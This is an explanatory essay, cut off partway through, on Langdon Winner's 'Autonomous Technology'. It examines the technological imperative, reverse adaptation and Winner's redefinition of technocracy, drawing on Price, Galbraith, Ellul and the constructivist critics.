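# Langdon Winner on Technocracy and the Technological Imperative in "Autonomous Technology"

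## What does Winner mean by a technological imperative?

Langdon Winner, born in 1944, is an American political theorist who moved from political science into science and technology studies, which examines how technology and society shape each other. He studied at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1960s and received his doctorate there in 1973. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) traces his subject to that campus. The university's leaders had turned it into a vast mechanism for research, training and social service, and its students were arguing about civil rights and the Vietnam War. In December 1964 a speaker on the steps of Sproul Hall told the crowd to put their bodies on the gears of the machine and make it stop. Winner dates his first glimpse of the problem to that speech. He was reading Thucydides, Hobbes and Marx in class, and he recalls that the old books always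 seemed to fit the dilemmas outside the classroom.

Winner's book examines a belief he calls *autonomous technology*, that technology has slipped out of human control and follows its own course. On page 13 he calls this idea "patently bizarre", at least on the surface, and then asks why so many intelligent people have held it, among them the physicist Werner Heisenberg and the economist John Kenneth Galbraith. His target is the ordinary opposing view, which he breaks into three parts on page 25: people know best what they have made, they have it under firm control, and technology is a neutral tool, good or bad according to how they use it. This view leaves out the work of getting a tool into working order before anyone can use it well or badly. With a large modern technology, that work may already have changed much of the surrounding society. Winner discusses this stage at the end of his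 second chapter, under the name of the technological imperative, and his later account of who rules an advanced society depends on it.

### The definition and its logic

Winner gives his definition on page 100, where he writes that "technologies are structures whose conditions of operation demand the restructuring of their environments." He immediately adds that he is specifying what needs to happen before an instrument works, not describing an occult force. "Demand" is shorthand for the fact that people who want a generator to run, for example, have to provide certain things, and an engineer can usually tell them what. On pages 11 and 12, he distinguishes apparatus (the physical devices) from technique (skills, methods, routines) and from organisation (factories, bureaucracies, research teams). Because "technologies" covers all three, a machine's environment consists largely of other technologies.

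Winner calls some of the requirements instrumental. An advanced apparatus is useless without people who have the right skills and an organisation that coordinates them, and those skills and that organisation would have no point without the apparatus. Other requirements are economic: energy, materials, labour and information. A new technique can turn something nobody had considered a resource into a scarce one. Winner's example is that there was no shortage of hearts before surgeons learned to transplant them. He concedes that one cannot always tell the two kinds of requirement apart.

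A rule of practical reasoning, which Winner states on page 101, connects them. If people want X and have chosen a suitable means to X, they must supply all the conditions under which that means operates, which he also calls "the entire set of means to the means". Kant called a command of this form a hypothetical imperative. Breaking the rule results in a device that does nothing or does the wrong thing, rather than in the absurd conclusion that comes from breaking a rule of logic.

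The rule also applies to its own results. If a device works only under conditions A, B and C, and B is itself a technology, then B has conditions too, and the list grows until it reaches things already in place. But the rule has two "ifs", so people who give up X, or find another way to get it, don't have to supply B. Much of the later argument about Winner is about how easy it is to do either.

A car requires many things that a person who only wanted to get to town faster did not have in mind. Winner names manufacture, repair, fuel supply and highways, and remarks that thousands of requirements lie behind them. A petrol car, for example, needs filling stations wherever it goes. The stations need deliveries, which require tank lorries, depots and a refinery. The refinery needs crude oil, which requires wells, pipelines and tankers, and it needs chemists and process engineers, whom some college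 has to train. The lorries need roads that can bear their weight, and builders surface those roads with bitumen from the refinery, so the roads and the fuel supply depend on each other. Roads also need land and money, so a government must be able to buy or seize land and collect taxes. Because strangers drive on these roads at speed, there must also be licences, traffic law and courts.

Winner's historical example comes from the economic historian David Landes, who describes the industrial revolution as a process in which "change begat change" (p. 102). Textile machinery created a demand for energy, and hence for coal and steam engines. Building the engines and machines required iron, and making iron required more coal and more power. Steam made the factory city possible, and the factory city used iron for its mills, water pipes and sewers. The need to move all these goods from the mines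 and to the markets led to the railway and the steamship, which burned more coal, used more iron and widened the market for what the factories made.

Some links in this chain are stronger than others, though. A steam engine stops without coal, so the word "must" is accurate there. But Landes writes that opportunity and new possibilities combined to produce the railway, which describes people seeing a profit as much as people meeting a requirement. Cotton mills had run on water power, and canals had carried coal. Winner comes close to admitting this when he remarks that with innovation the possibilities widen "but so do the demands". His example better supports the claim that technologies lead to other technologies than the claim that each step was necessary.

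### How a requirement becomes a duty

So far "must" has referred roughly to what a technology needs in order to work. On page 102 Winner argues that it also becomes a moral standard by which people judge whether a proposal is sane or mad. This happens when a technical system keeps people alive, so that failing to meet its requirements brings suffering or death. His example is electricity. Once a society has chosen to run the basic activities of life on electrical apparatus, it "absolutely must" have the means of supply and must build as many power plants as it needs, and anyone who objects looks malicious or stupid.

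The step depends on overlooking the first of the two "ifs" and on using the word "need" loosely. Nobody can seriously give up staying alive, so the conditional sounds like a command. A hospital needs electricity for its ventilators, but it does not follow that a city needs all the electricity its shop windows use, and a utility's demand forecast counts both. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, published three years after the book, Winner (1980) observes that people answer appeals to liberty, justice or equality by saying that this is "no way to run a railroad". His observation about how people reason can be true even where the alleged necessity is false.

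Adaptation can also come before the technology. Governments of poorer nations study the industrial ones, list the preconditions and put them into effect first, so that, as Winner says on page 104, in a certain sense "the effects antedate the cause". The planners are acting on a forecast based on countries that already have the technology. Their list can be very long. Winner quotes the economist W. W. Rostow, who says that warm family ties "must" give way, in some degree, to impersonal judgement of how well a person performs a function, and hierarchies of land and tradition to new ones. Winner comments that whole cultures have to be "literally ripped apart and reassembled" before take-off. This "must" is much weaker than the one for coal. Winner himself reports on page 76 that Japan's technical arrangements reflect its own traditions and differ from those that do the same jobs in Italy or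 the United States, which is hard to square with one fixed list of cultural preconditions.

Winner sees the same logic in every serious decision, which commits the person who makes it to further acts that sustain it. Anyone who has had a child, he writes, "knows this logic full well". He thinks a technology differs only in that its conditions are more routine and more extensive. The comparison is useful because it traces the necessity to a commitment that somebody made. But it fails in a way that matters for politics, because most people who live with a power grid or a road system, unlike most parents, did not make the choice that binds them. Winner makes that point himself earlier in the chapter, when he follows Marx in saying that each generation receives its productive forces from the one before.

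### Inevitability, determinism and drift

Three other ideas have similar names, and a case from pages 86 to 88 helps to distinguish them. Drawing on a study by the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, Winner describes how the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland whom he calls Lapps, an older name, replaced dogsleds and skis with snowmobiles in the 1960s. Snowmobiles let herders do the annual roundup in one operation, so they gave up the winter herding that had kept the reindeer tame, and the animals went wild. Fewer calves were born, possibly because the chases strained pregnant females. Because the machines cost money to buy and maintain, many families had to sell livestock and eventually left herding. A highly egalitarian society very quickly became divided into clear winners and losers.

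Winner's technological imperative covers what a device needs in order to work once people have chosen it. The Skolts' snowmobile arrived because a schoolteacher wanted one for fishing trips, but it would have stood idle without cash, fuel and repairs. Such requirements would apply just as much if people had been entirely free to refuse the device. In popular speech, the phrase means that somebody will build whatever engineers can build. Winner discusses that idea on pages 68 to 73 without calling it a technological imperative. Heisenberg, interned with other German physicists when the news of Hiroshima came, reasoned that if Otto Hahn had not discovered uranium fission, another physicist might have found it a few years later. J. Robert Oppenheimer told a hearing in 1954 that the hydrogen bomb programme of 1951 was "technically so sweet" that one could no longer argue against it. Both men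 were explaining how a device comes to exist.

Technological determinism, in the strongest sense Winner describes (pages 75 and 76), combines two hypotheses about society as a whole. The first is that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition affecting all its social patterns. The second is that technical change is the single most important source of social change. He holds that nobody can prove this, because historians cannot isolate one cause from others such as climate, religion and markets, and because society also shapes its tools. He keeps a milder version, in which people mostly adapt to the technology they inherit and seldom have a real choice about it. Pelto's evidence fits the milder version. The snowmobile changed a great deal, but differences between individual herders affected who did better, and Pelto found determinism too simple to explain what he saw.

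The wild herds and the missing calves are examples of what Winner calls technological drift. Many innovations interact in ways that no person or institution anticipated, and society goes wherever the accumulated results take it. Winner writes on page 97 that unintended consequences are "not *not* intended", meaning that the original plan seldom contained anything to prevent them. People expect a technology to do more than they ask of it and assume the extra effects will be good. He calls this a "voluntary determinism". A side effect can go unnoticed for decades, while an unmet requirement becomes obvious as soon as someone tries to start the machine. The distinction is not always clear, since he also says on page 104 that people do not always know a technology's requirements when they adopt it.

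A study that predicts a side effect may let people avoid it and keep the device, but if it predicts a requirement, they must meet it or do without the device. Forecasts of requirements are therefore most useful before people commit themselves. In 1977 Winner doubted that more research data would cure drift, but in *The Democratic Shaping of Technology*, Winner (2021) laments the end of the Office of Technology Assessment, the small body that advised the US Congress on new technologies until Republicans cut off its funding in 1995. He had wanted it to include ordinary citizens.

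### Do the requirements leave a choice of design?

The main objection concerns the second "if", the one about having chosen a means. In the 1980s the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker developed an approach to technology called social constructivism, and their best-known case is the bicycle. In the late nineteenth century several designs were in use, and different groups judged them by different standards. Young men liked the high-wheeler because it was fast and daring to ride, while many women and older riders thought it dangerous because it threw people over the handlebars. The low bicycle with air tyres won after these groups had come to agree on what a bicycle was for. On this view, engineering alone did not determine which design won, and a historian who starts from the winning design will mistake its requirements for the requirements of cycling.

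In *Critical Theory of Technology*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg turns the point into a political programme. He argues that people must choose among "the variety of possible technologies and paths of progress", and that this variety is what matters. He complains that those who see technology as a neutral tool share a "take it or leave it" attitude with those who, like the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, see it as an all-consuming system, because neither side thinks of redesigning it. A review of Feenberg's *Between Reason and Experience* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the determinism he opposes as a belief that progress follows a single line set by functional necessities. If progress can follow several lines, a requirement can be met in more than one way, so needing transport does not necessarily mean needing refineries. Around 1900, for example, Americans could buy steam,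 electric and petrol cars, each with its own further requirements. Feenberg does not suppose that the public makes such choices at present. *Subversive Rationalization* (Feenberg 1992) assigns them largely to corporate and military leaders and to professional bodies such as those of physicians and engineers.

Winner had granted much of this in the 1980 essay, where he takes what he calls a "both/and" position. Some technologies are flexible. California's mechanical tomato harvester cost more than $50,000, which suited only large growers, and between the early 1960s and 1973 the number of growers fell from about 4,000 to about 600. Because the machine handled fruit roughly, researchers bred a harder and less tasty tomato, which is a small example of a technological imperative. Yet Winner attributes the social result to a long habit of agricultural research that favoured big business, rather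 than to a fixed property of mechanical harvesting. He notes that a later design change, the addition of electronic sorters, shifted wealth and power again.

Winner calls other technologies intractable. An atom bomb needs a centralised and rigid chain of command under any kind of government, and in his view no alternative design would make a significant difference. Feenberg's complaint applies directly to this class, because Winner says outright that the decisive choice is whether to adopt such a technology at all. He defends this position by limiting what he means by "required". He means practically necessary, as wheels are to a car, and holds that nothing human beings make is required "in an absolute sense". He also argues that people have the most latitude when they first introduce a technology, and that equipment, investment and habit fix the choice afterwards. This argument answers the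 constructivists better than the example of the bomb does, because it accepts their account of how designs begin but denies that the same openness lasts.

Winner confronted the constructivists directly in an address that closed a 1991 conference in Puerto Rico. Aibar (1996), in *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology*, remembers the address as somewhat provocative. The argument appeared as a journal article in 1993, *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty*. Winner charged that constructivists explain where technologies come from but lose interest in how they then affect people. He argued that they study the groups that helped shape a design and overlook those that were excluded. He also said they pay too little attention to deeper economic and cultural patterns and take no stand on whether the outcome was good. Brey, in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of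 Technology*, cites Winner's work as a critique of the approach and Feenberg's as an attempt to build it into philosophy.

None of these charges shows that a given technology had only one workable design, so the 1993 article is incomplete as a defence of the imperative. Its first charge does help, because a suburb built around petrol cars still needs petrol even though the petrol car won through a contest among social groups. Countries that are now replacing those cars with electric ones provide evidence for both sides. Another design was available all along, but changing over to it requires a new set of means to the means: charging points, stronger grids and retrained mechanics.

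The imperative therefore applies only to people who have already committed themselves to a particular design, and its force depends on how hard that design is to change. It does not establish that any particular arrangement, especially a social one, is truly required. Winner runs into this difficulty with the railways, which the business historian Alfred Chandler held required a central hierarchy of salaried managers. Winner finds strong evidence that large systems are compatible with such control, but he mentions worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia and team assembly in Swedish car factories, and leaves open whether the hierarchy is a requirement. Settling that question requires someone who knows the system well enough to say what would stop without the managers, and Winner had observed in the 1977 book that most people understand very little of the technology that affects their lives.

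## Do scientists and engineers rule a technological society?

Most people cannot check for themselves what a large technical system requires, so it is natural to suspect that those who can will end up in charge. For about four centuries, writers have predicted technocracy, which ordinarily means rule by scientists, engineers or other technical experts. Winner takes up the prediction in his fourth chapter (pp. 135-172), before giving the word a meaning of his own. He finds that no such group rules any liberal democracy, but argues that this finding settles much less than political scientists have supposed.

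### The classical case for expert rule

The English philosopher Francis Bacon left *New Atlantis* unfinished when he died in 1626. In it, sailors land on the island of Bensalem and learn of its scientific academy, Salomon's House, which has research stations all over the kingdom and whose members decide which of their findings to reveal to the state. Bensalem has a king and governors, but Bacon gives them almost nothing to do. When a Father of the House visits a city, its officials walk behind his chariot while he silently blesses the crowd. Winner notices that Bacon never explains why the islanders are happy, and doubts the standard reading of the book as a portrait of a perfect scientific state.

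Winner finds two ideas in Bacon that later technocratic writers hardly changed (p. 139). The first is that power is ultimately the power of nature, which science releases and technique puts to use, so wealth, popularity and social standing are weak beside it. The second is that authority comes from knowledge and results, so the people a society cannot do without are entitled to govern it. The second idea is weaker, because a city cannot do without its sewer workers either, and nobody concludes that they should run it.

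Henri de Saint-Simon, a French social theorist, turned these ideas into a constitution. He complained that the leaders of the French Revolution had tried to improve the machinery of government when they should have put administration first. His proposed parliament had three houses. Two hundred engineers and a smaller number of poets, painters, architects and musicians would draw up a plan for all of France in the Chamber of Inventions. Mathematicians and pure scientists would judge the plan in the Chamber of Review, and working industrialists would carry it out in the Chamber of Deputies. Members would gain their seats through professional competence rather than public election.

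A century later the American economist Thorstein Veblen excluded industrialists from the group that should rule. He held that businessmen kept output below what the machines could produce because they cared only about price and profit, and he called this sabotage. Since engineers already operated the industrial system, he wanted them to take control of it, perhaps through a general strike. But he admitted that they had no organisation capable of doing so.

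Writers disagree about who belongs to the ruling group, but they all place the general public outside it. Winner argues on pages 146 and 147 that this contradicts the central idea of liberal politics, that those who govern must represent the governed and answer to them. He says the classical technocrats had no interest in a compromise in which the people vote on the goals and the experts choose the means, because they thought the benefits of technology so plain that nobody needed to ask the public what it wanted. A liberal may reply that elected representatives can master the technical questions on the voters' behalf. The technocrats answer that representatives, like the voters, will be reduced to "functional irrelevance", since the system would run just as well without them.

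The compromise is also harder to carry out than it sounds. Voters who choose cheap electricity have not chosen between a dam that floods a valley and a coal plant that dirties a city's air. If experts make that choice, they are deciding about goals, even though they appear to be deciding about means.

### The search for a ruling group

To find out whether the technocrats were right about actual governments, Winner turns to the theory of elites, a branch of social science that began with Vilfredo Pareto, Gaetano Mosca and Robert Michels. He lists five marks by which political scientists recognise an elite (p. 148). Its members come from similar social backgrounds, share an ideology, want power in general rather than over one matter, can communicate and act together, and have direct access to positions of command.

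Technical experts come closest to the fifth mark. They plan, advise, administer and lobby, and they have a large influence for their numbers. But they share no social position or ideology, they don't act as a body, and most of them want little beyond the concerns of their own professions. Winner relies here on American studies of scientists after the Second World War and on French studies of technically trained officials. Victor Ferkiss concluded from the American case that scientists were one group among many competing for power, and far from the strongest. Jean Meynaud concluded that technicians had not gained predominant control of any government of the time.

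Howard Scott's Technocracy Inc., which drew on Veblen, proposed to reorganise the whole American economy under a single plan that the best technicians would carry out. In the 1930s and 1940s its grey-suited members crossed the country in convoys of identical grey cars. They won some enthusiasts in Pismo Beach, California, but the public and the engineers ignored them.

Winner then argues, on page 150, that the absence of an elite does not solve the political problem. Suppose that the engineers who advise on a dam, the doctors who advise on a drug and the economists who advise on a tax have never met, vote for different parties and want only to do their jobs well. They meet almost none of the criteria for an elite, yet an ordinary voter may have no effective say in any of the three decisions. Winner thinks that political scientists missed this because they assumed power was held at the top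 of society and looked for people trying to get there. He is equally unimpressed by the pluralists, who see power spread among many groups and conclude that democracy is working well. Power can be spread among dozens of groups even when most citizens belong to none of them.

This reasoning is sound, but it leaves researchers without the five marks, which at least gave them something to look for. Winner offers no replacement for judging when experts have more influence than a democracy can tolerate. Instead, he examines two American authors who had described how experts share power without forming a ruling class.

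### Price's four estates

In *The Scientific Estate* (1965), the political scientist Don K. Price argued that science had brought government and private business closer together, made public administration more complex and upset the constitution's checks and balances. In his account, politicians still made the final decisions on policy, but scientists, professionals or administrators often made the first proposals. Price called this a diffusion of sovereignty and looked for rules that might govern it. Guston (2000) explains in *Making Space for Science Policy* that Price wanted to reconcile a free but accountable science with representative democracy. He took his model from the medieval division of society into estates.

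Price's scientific estate does pure research and answers to the standards of the scientific disciplines. The professional estate, which includes engineers and physicians, applies particular kinds of knowledge for clients and employers, but under its own codes of competence and ethics. The administrative estate consists of managers in government and corporations, who draw on many kinds of expertise to carry out their superiors' aims. The political estate consists of elected leaders. Guston credits Price with placing administrators and professionals between science and politics.

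Price arranged the four estates along a spectrum from truth to power. He argued that estates closer to truth deserve more freedom and self-government, while those closer to power have less right to organise as closed bodies and must submit more to the judgement of voters. Under this rule, a chemist who studies whether a compound is poisonous should be free of political interference, but the officials who set a legal limit for it should answer to someone voters can remove.

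Winner calls Price's book the strongest work on science and politics then available and accepts its evidence. But he distrusts how well everything turns out in it, since Price's description of Washington is identical to his ideal of good government. The checks in Price's system depend on respect for knowledge rather than on law, so Winner asks what politicians know that the other estates need (p. 157). Price's answer seems to be very little. He spends much of the later part of the book on ways to keep the president and Congress advised, and he says ordinary citizens cannot understand science and do not usually elect people who know more about it. Winner concludes that "ignorance is the foundation of the new legitimacy" (p. 160).

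The objection rests on an assumption that favors the technocrats, namely that only technical knowledge counts. A politician may have other important knowledge, such as who will bear a project's burdens and which compromise will last. Politicians also control budgets, and the members of Congress who closed the Office of Technology Assessment did not have to match its staff's expertise to do so. Winner's point therefore gives more reason to doubt that politicians can direct technology intelligently than to doubt that they can stop the experts, which is still a crude form of control.

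Price observed that in fields such as weapons development, government and industry had come to resemble a corporation and its subsidiary more than a buyer and a seller. Winner's other objection is that after the second chapter Price treats this fusion as a fact of life and leaves it alone (pp. 160-161). H. L. Nieburg and other critics had described how it worked. Under cost-plus contracts, the government reimbursed a company's expenses and added a fee, so wasteful spending could raise the company's income. Congressional committees, officials, corporate managers, scientists and engineers all benefited from the programmes, and if the four estates have the same interest, they have no reason to check one another.

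Price was slightly less complacent than this suggests. According to the summary on ValoreBooks' *Scientific Estate* page, he feared that executive agencies and congressional committees with a common interest in technological programmes might gain power without adequate responsibility. This fear is close to Nieburg's complaint, but it concerns the public bodies that pay for the programmes, and Winner is at least as worried about the companies that receive the money.

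### Galbraith's technostructure

In *The New Industrial State*, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1967) argued that control of the large corporation had passed to the "technostructure", which he defined as everyone who brings specialised knowledge, talent or experience to the corporation's group decisions. This group is far larger than the management. It extends from the most senior officials down to, but not including, employees who simply follow instructions or routine.

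Galbraith derived the technostructure from five "imperatives of technology", which Winner lists on page 163. Sophisticated technology lengthens the time between starting and finishing a task, requires a lot of capital, commits that capital inflexibly to one purpose, requires specialised workers, and requires an elaborate organisation to coordinate them. A firm that spends heavily years before its first sale cannot leave its supplies, prices and customers to chance, so it has to plan and make its forecasts come true. In a passage quoted by a reviewer in The New York Review of Books, Galbraith wrote that these imperatives, "not the images of ideology", determine the shape of economic society.

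Galbraith uses "imperative" more loosely than Winner, who defines it as a condition a device needs to work at all. A car will run whether or not anyone has advertised it, but its manufacturer needs assured customers to recover its investment. In a different economy, a government might absorb the loss. Galbraith's list therefore describes what a business needs to profit from advanced technology, so it partly reflects the demands of business.

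Galbraith held that the technostructure mainly wants autonomy. It earns enough profit to keep the stockholders quiet and then pursues other aims. According to Skidelsky's *Whatever happened to the New Industrial State?* (1996), these are chiefly its own security and the growth of the firm. Winner stresses that the technostructure's members need not be hungry for power. If the experts at corporation X fail to do what the technology requires, a similar group at corporation Y or Z certainly will (p. 164). Replacing individual experts would therefore change little, since any equally well-prepared group would act the same way. Galbraith's warning example is Henry Ford, whose attempt to keep personal control of his company ended disastrously in the 1940s.

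This argument depends on there being rivals who can punish a firm for holding back, but Galbraith also says large corporations have escaped much of the pressure of the market. Winner sees the difficulty and answers that firms still compete to find the most effective technical arrangement. But a company that needs only a respectable profit, and gets it from military contracts, can decline a promising project for a long time. The claim that somebody else will act is more convincing where a technical lead decides who gets the next contract.

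Economics textbooks usually begin with consumers' preferences, which determine what firms make. Galbraith called this the accepted sequence and proposed a "revised sequence" that runs the other way. His son, the economist James K. Galbraith, writes in his foreword to the 2007 edition of Galbraith's book that large firms start from what design and technology make possible, decide what they like, and then use advertising and consumer finance to make sure it sells. He adds that firms manage demand with considerable but imperfect success, and that his father did not consider manipulating affluent people's tastes the gravest social ill.

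John Kenneth Galbraith worried more about the same reversal reaching the state. Corporations depend on government for trained workers, steady demand and military orders, and both want growth. Winner reports Galbraith's fear that the industrial system's goals would become the only ones society took seriously, while housing, health care, the arts and the welfare of the poor were neglected (pp. 166-167).

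Galbraith wanted the public to take the state back. In a later book, *Economics and the Public Purpose*, he proposed progressive taxation, the regulation of prices and production, unions for white-collar workers and firmer control of public spending. Winner asks who is left to demand any of this. By Galbraith's own account, the unions have made peace with the corporation, the politicians cooperate with it and the consumers want what it sells. Galbraith's answer was the "educational and scientific estate", and The New Republic's review *Government and the Corporations* also highlights his appeal to intellectuals and universities. But Galbraith had shown that most academic disciplines, including his own, had adapted to industry. Winner mocks the hope that reform will come from the only fields Galbraith exempted, which were the classics, the humanities and some of the social sciences ("Oh, bright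 hope in yonder classics department!", p. 168).

The inconsistency is real, but one can also resolve it by concluding that Galbraith exaggerated how completely the technostructure had absorbed everyone else. Winner gives some evidence for this on the first page of his chapter, where he mentions the veto of a supersonic transport programme. Congress stopped funding that airliner in 1971 after a long public campaign against it, although the aerospace industry and the president wanted to build it. The cancellation fell far short of Galbraith's programme of reform, but it shows that people outside the technostructure could still block a project.

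### Votes for experts, and the question of owners

Winner is most interested in an idea that both authors take for granted, "a new notion of political enfranchisement" (p. 170), under which the votes that matter take place at a high level of technical understanding. People qualify to vote by showing their credentials, and their influence depends on the information or theoretical insight they can contribute. Average citizens, consumers, small stockholders and home-grown politicians have lost their place. Galbraith objects to the values that the system serves, but not to its limits on who can vote.

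This arrangement doesn't require a ruling class, so the failure to find an elite doesn't rule it out. It also gives experts less power than Saint-Simon's parliament would have. Only people with knowledge relevant to a problem have a say in it, which makes most experts laypeople most of the time. A metallurgist, for example, has a say in choosing an alloy but not in managing a pension fund.

Winner's list of the disenfranchised includes the small stockholder but not the large one. He admits on page 169 that technocratic writers have to play down the influence of owners and financiers to make their case. Price thought people's political functions now depended on what they knew rather than the property they owned, and Galbraith thought stockholders were too numerous and too contented to reassert themselves. Winner wonders whether the technostructure acts only as long as the financial and business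 elite allow it, within limits nobody needs to spell out, but says he cannot settle the question. In a note, he cites the sociologist G. William Domhoff's view that a business aristocracy still chooses the experts and gives them orders. The Marxist political theorist Ralph Miliband was also suspicious of Galbraith's book, which he saw as another version of the familiar thesis that capitalism had changed so much that nobody needed to abolish it.

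As late as the 1978 edition, according to his son's foreword, Galbraith maintained that financiers were losing their old power to ration capital and so decide which firms survived. A year later Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, and in the early 1980s interest rates of 20 per cent devastated much of American industry. James K. Galbraith defends his father by arguing that bankers could not direct a corporation's strategy because they could not understand its technical work, and that their power was mainly destructive. But a financier who can ruin a firm can limit what its engineers do without understanding its products, and Winner had asked about limits of this kind.

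## If experts do not rule, what does?

Winner opens his fifth chapter (p. 173) by saying that the question "who governs?" gives a lopsided view of technology and politics, because researchers who ask it look for powerful people and compare their influence. He accepts that the question matters but adds another, "What governs?" He wants to know whether an advanced society operates under requirements that hold regardless of the character of the people in office. If so, a researcher could identify every official and adviser in Washington and still miss much of what determines their decisions.

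Winner assembles his answer from earlier critics of technology, including Lewis Mumford, Herbert Marcuse and above all Jacques Ellul, and calls it the theory of technological politics. The theory describes a growing tendency and does not try to cover everything that happens in a society (p. 175). Its two halves are the technological imperative, meaning what people must supply for a technology to work, and reverse adaptation, which he defines as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means" (p. 229).

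### How ends come to fit the means

Winner thinks that in large technical systems people rarely choose a goal, pick a tool, use it and judge the result by the goal, although they usually imagine that they do. One of his examples is the American college entrance test of the 1970s (p. 235). Computers scored the test by reading pencil marks, so it could not measure writing. An official of the testing organisation reported teachers' warnings that schools would stop valuing writing if the test did not require it. Nobody had decided that writing mattered less, but teachers were changing education to suit a test that was supposed to measure it.

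In Winner's argument about organisations (pp. 238-241), the parts of a large system depend on one another, so a failure in one can stop the rest. Its managers therefore plan ahead, as Galbraith's large firms do, and try to control anything that might interrupt the plan. But a plan can fail because the public changes its mind about what it wants. The purposes that people built the system to serve then become another source of uncertainty, and the managers have a reason to control those too. Winner often writes as if the system itself did this, but on page 242 he explains that he means large bodies of machines and people, with the people "fully present, acting, and thinking".

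He then describes five patterns of reverse adaptation (pp. 242-250). One is control of the market. Drawing on Galbraith, he explains that a firm can buy its supplier, grow big enough to dictate prices to smaller companies, or sign long contracts that settle prices and quantities in advance. Galbraith's examples include General Motors and U.S. Steel. Another pattern is control of the regulators. Railways, oil companies, food and drug producers and utilities have come to dominate agencies that were supposed to restrain them. Winner thinks the best examples are public bodies, such as the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways and has largely been able to set its own terms.

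Neither pattern depends much on advanced technology. Sugar growers and taxi owners have also won favourable rules from governments, though they run nothing as technically complex as a power grid. Well-organised interests do such things when they can. To connect the two patterns with technology, Winner needs his earlier claim that technical requirements make the organisations so large and so anxious for control.

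The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) is a better example, because its problem came from having a huge technical capability and no further use for it. After landing astronauts on the Moon, it proposed a space shuttle, a new kind of aircraft, planetary exploration and colonies in space. Winner says the underlying argument was always that the country should not break up the aerospace team. He hypothesizes (p. 245) that if society considers a system important, and the system needs a new purpose to survive, society will support that purpose whatever its value. NASA's history only partly supports this hypothesis. President Nixon approved the shuttle in 1972, but Congress never paid for the colonies, and the agency's share of the federal budget fell from more than 4 per cent in 1966 to about 1 per cent in the mid-1970s.

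Companies also create the needs they serve, as in Galbraith's revised sequence. Winner refuses to call such needs false. A man who says he must have an automatic garage door opener really does want one, but largely because somebody needed him to want it. Winner concedes that people's needs have always depended on what their society could make, but he argues that deliberate manipulation is now much greater than in any earlier period (p. 248). This is plausible, though he offers no measure of it.

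In the last pattern, an organisation announces a crisis, either a shortage or a threat. When it asks for more money to deal with a shortage, it often controls nearly all the information about whether it needs the money. Outsiders can see that electricity is scarce, but they are seldom prepared to ask what alternatives exist. Winner mentions power companies that spent millions advertising luxury appliances while warning of an energy crisis, and calls this "double reverse adaptation". He accepts that a shortage may be real.

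Winner's example of a threat comes from the Department of Defense, which he accuses of finding a "gap" in the country's defences whenever Congress loses interest in new weapons. He says this works best when defence systems on two continents can each justify their growth by what the other is doing, which he calls "the perfect circle" (p. 250). Unlike the power companies' behaviour, the circle can continue without deception. A journalist who investigates a shortage may find that it is exaggerated, but the other side's missiles may be real, and that is a reason to build more. Governments can still interrupt the circle. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles, and both largely kept to it for decades.

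### Technocracy without technocrats

On page 258 Winner redefines technocracy as the condition in which technological imperatives and reverse adaptation appear to a whole society as overwhelming necessity. He adds that "it matters little who in specific obeys the imperative". Those who obey it may have no technical training and need not work at any central point of decision. The kind of decision matters more, and it is one that any intelligent person in authority would have to make, given accurate information about the state of the society's technology.

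A senator whose state contains an aircraft factory can vote for a new bomber without understanding how its wings work, because she knows how many of her constituents build them. The reasoning, as Winner gives it (pp. 245–246), is that the aerospace firms need the contracts, cities such as Seattle and Los Angeles need the firms, and therefore the nation needs the aircraft. Voters can follow this as easily as senators can. Anyone who acts on it will seem a realist (p. 260), while anyone who asks what the bomber is for will seem not to understand politics. The revised definition thus avoids the problem that defeated the search for an elite, because Price's politicians and Galbraith's corporate specialists face the same factories and power stations, even though they differ in background and in how much they know.

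The definition covers both real and false necessities, but the phrase "accurate information" fits only the real ones. The two call for different responses. An independent audit could expose an exaggerated shortage within months, while a city that wanted to stop depending on pumped water would have to rebuild its water supply.

The person in office also probably matters more than Winner suggests. He mentions the "endless crusade for a new manned bomber" (p. 259) as a typical reverse-adapted goal. President Carter cancelled production of the B-1 bomber in June 1977, the year Winner's book appeared, and President Reagan revived it in 1981. Each time, electing a different president changed the decision, although the bomber's return supports Winner's view that pressure for such projects outlasts any one politician.

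### The break with Ellul

Ellul had argued in *The Technological Society* that technical progress leads to one central state. His model was electricity networks, which can exist separately for a while, but engineers soon find that joining them lowers costs and solves practical problems. Ellul expected every field to acquire a central organisation in the same way. These organisations would need coordination, which only the state could provide. A small class of planners and technicians would then hold power in what was formally still a democracy.

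Winner agrees that large systems tend to absorb whatever they depend on, but he thinks Ellul misjudged the last step (p. 255). By the time a society has electricity, oil and aerospace industries of the required size, the people who run them have already learned to manage markets, regulators and public opinion. They have the motive and the means to resist a central planner. They will ask the state for subsidies and favourable laws without giving up control of their own affairs. Winner therefore concludes that the large systems govern the state (p. 261), the reverse of what Ellul predicted.

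Winner observes that most influential organisations were still trying to make hierarchy succeed, and he does not rest this argument on the popular idea that large organisations were becoming democratic. Some writers had concluded that democracy was inevitable, and Winner remarks that in 1789 they would have invented "the self-storming Bastille". They drew their conclusion from research which had found that rigid hierarchies work badly where tasks require expertise and nobody can specify the results in advance.

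Winner infers his prediction from reverse adaptation and offers little direct evidence for it. The American cases fit the prediction, but France, where Ellul lived, fits it less well because the government nationalised most of the electricity industry in 1946 and put it under a single company. State ownership does not guarantee state control, however. Soviet planners had formal authority over nearly every factory, yet they struggled for decades with ministries and managers who hoarded materials and understated what they could produce. If Winner is right, revolutionaries who take over the state will gain less control than they expect.

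### Does it matter who owns the machines?

On pages 263 and 264, Winner raises the Marxist objection that his account does not go far enough. On this view, what he calls imperatives and reverse adaptation are really traces of a ruling class, which arranges policy to suit its interests so skilfully that the result looks necessary. The objection does not require a conspiracy, since Marx held that competition compels individual capitalists to act as they do.

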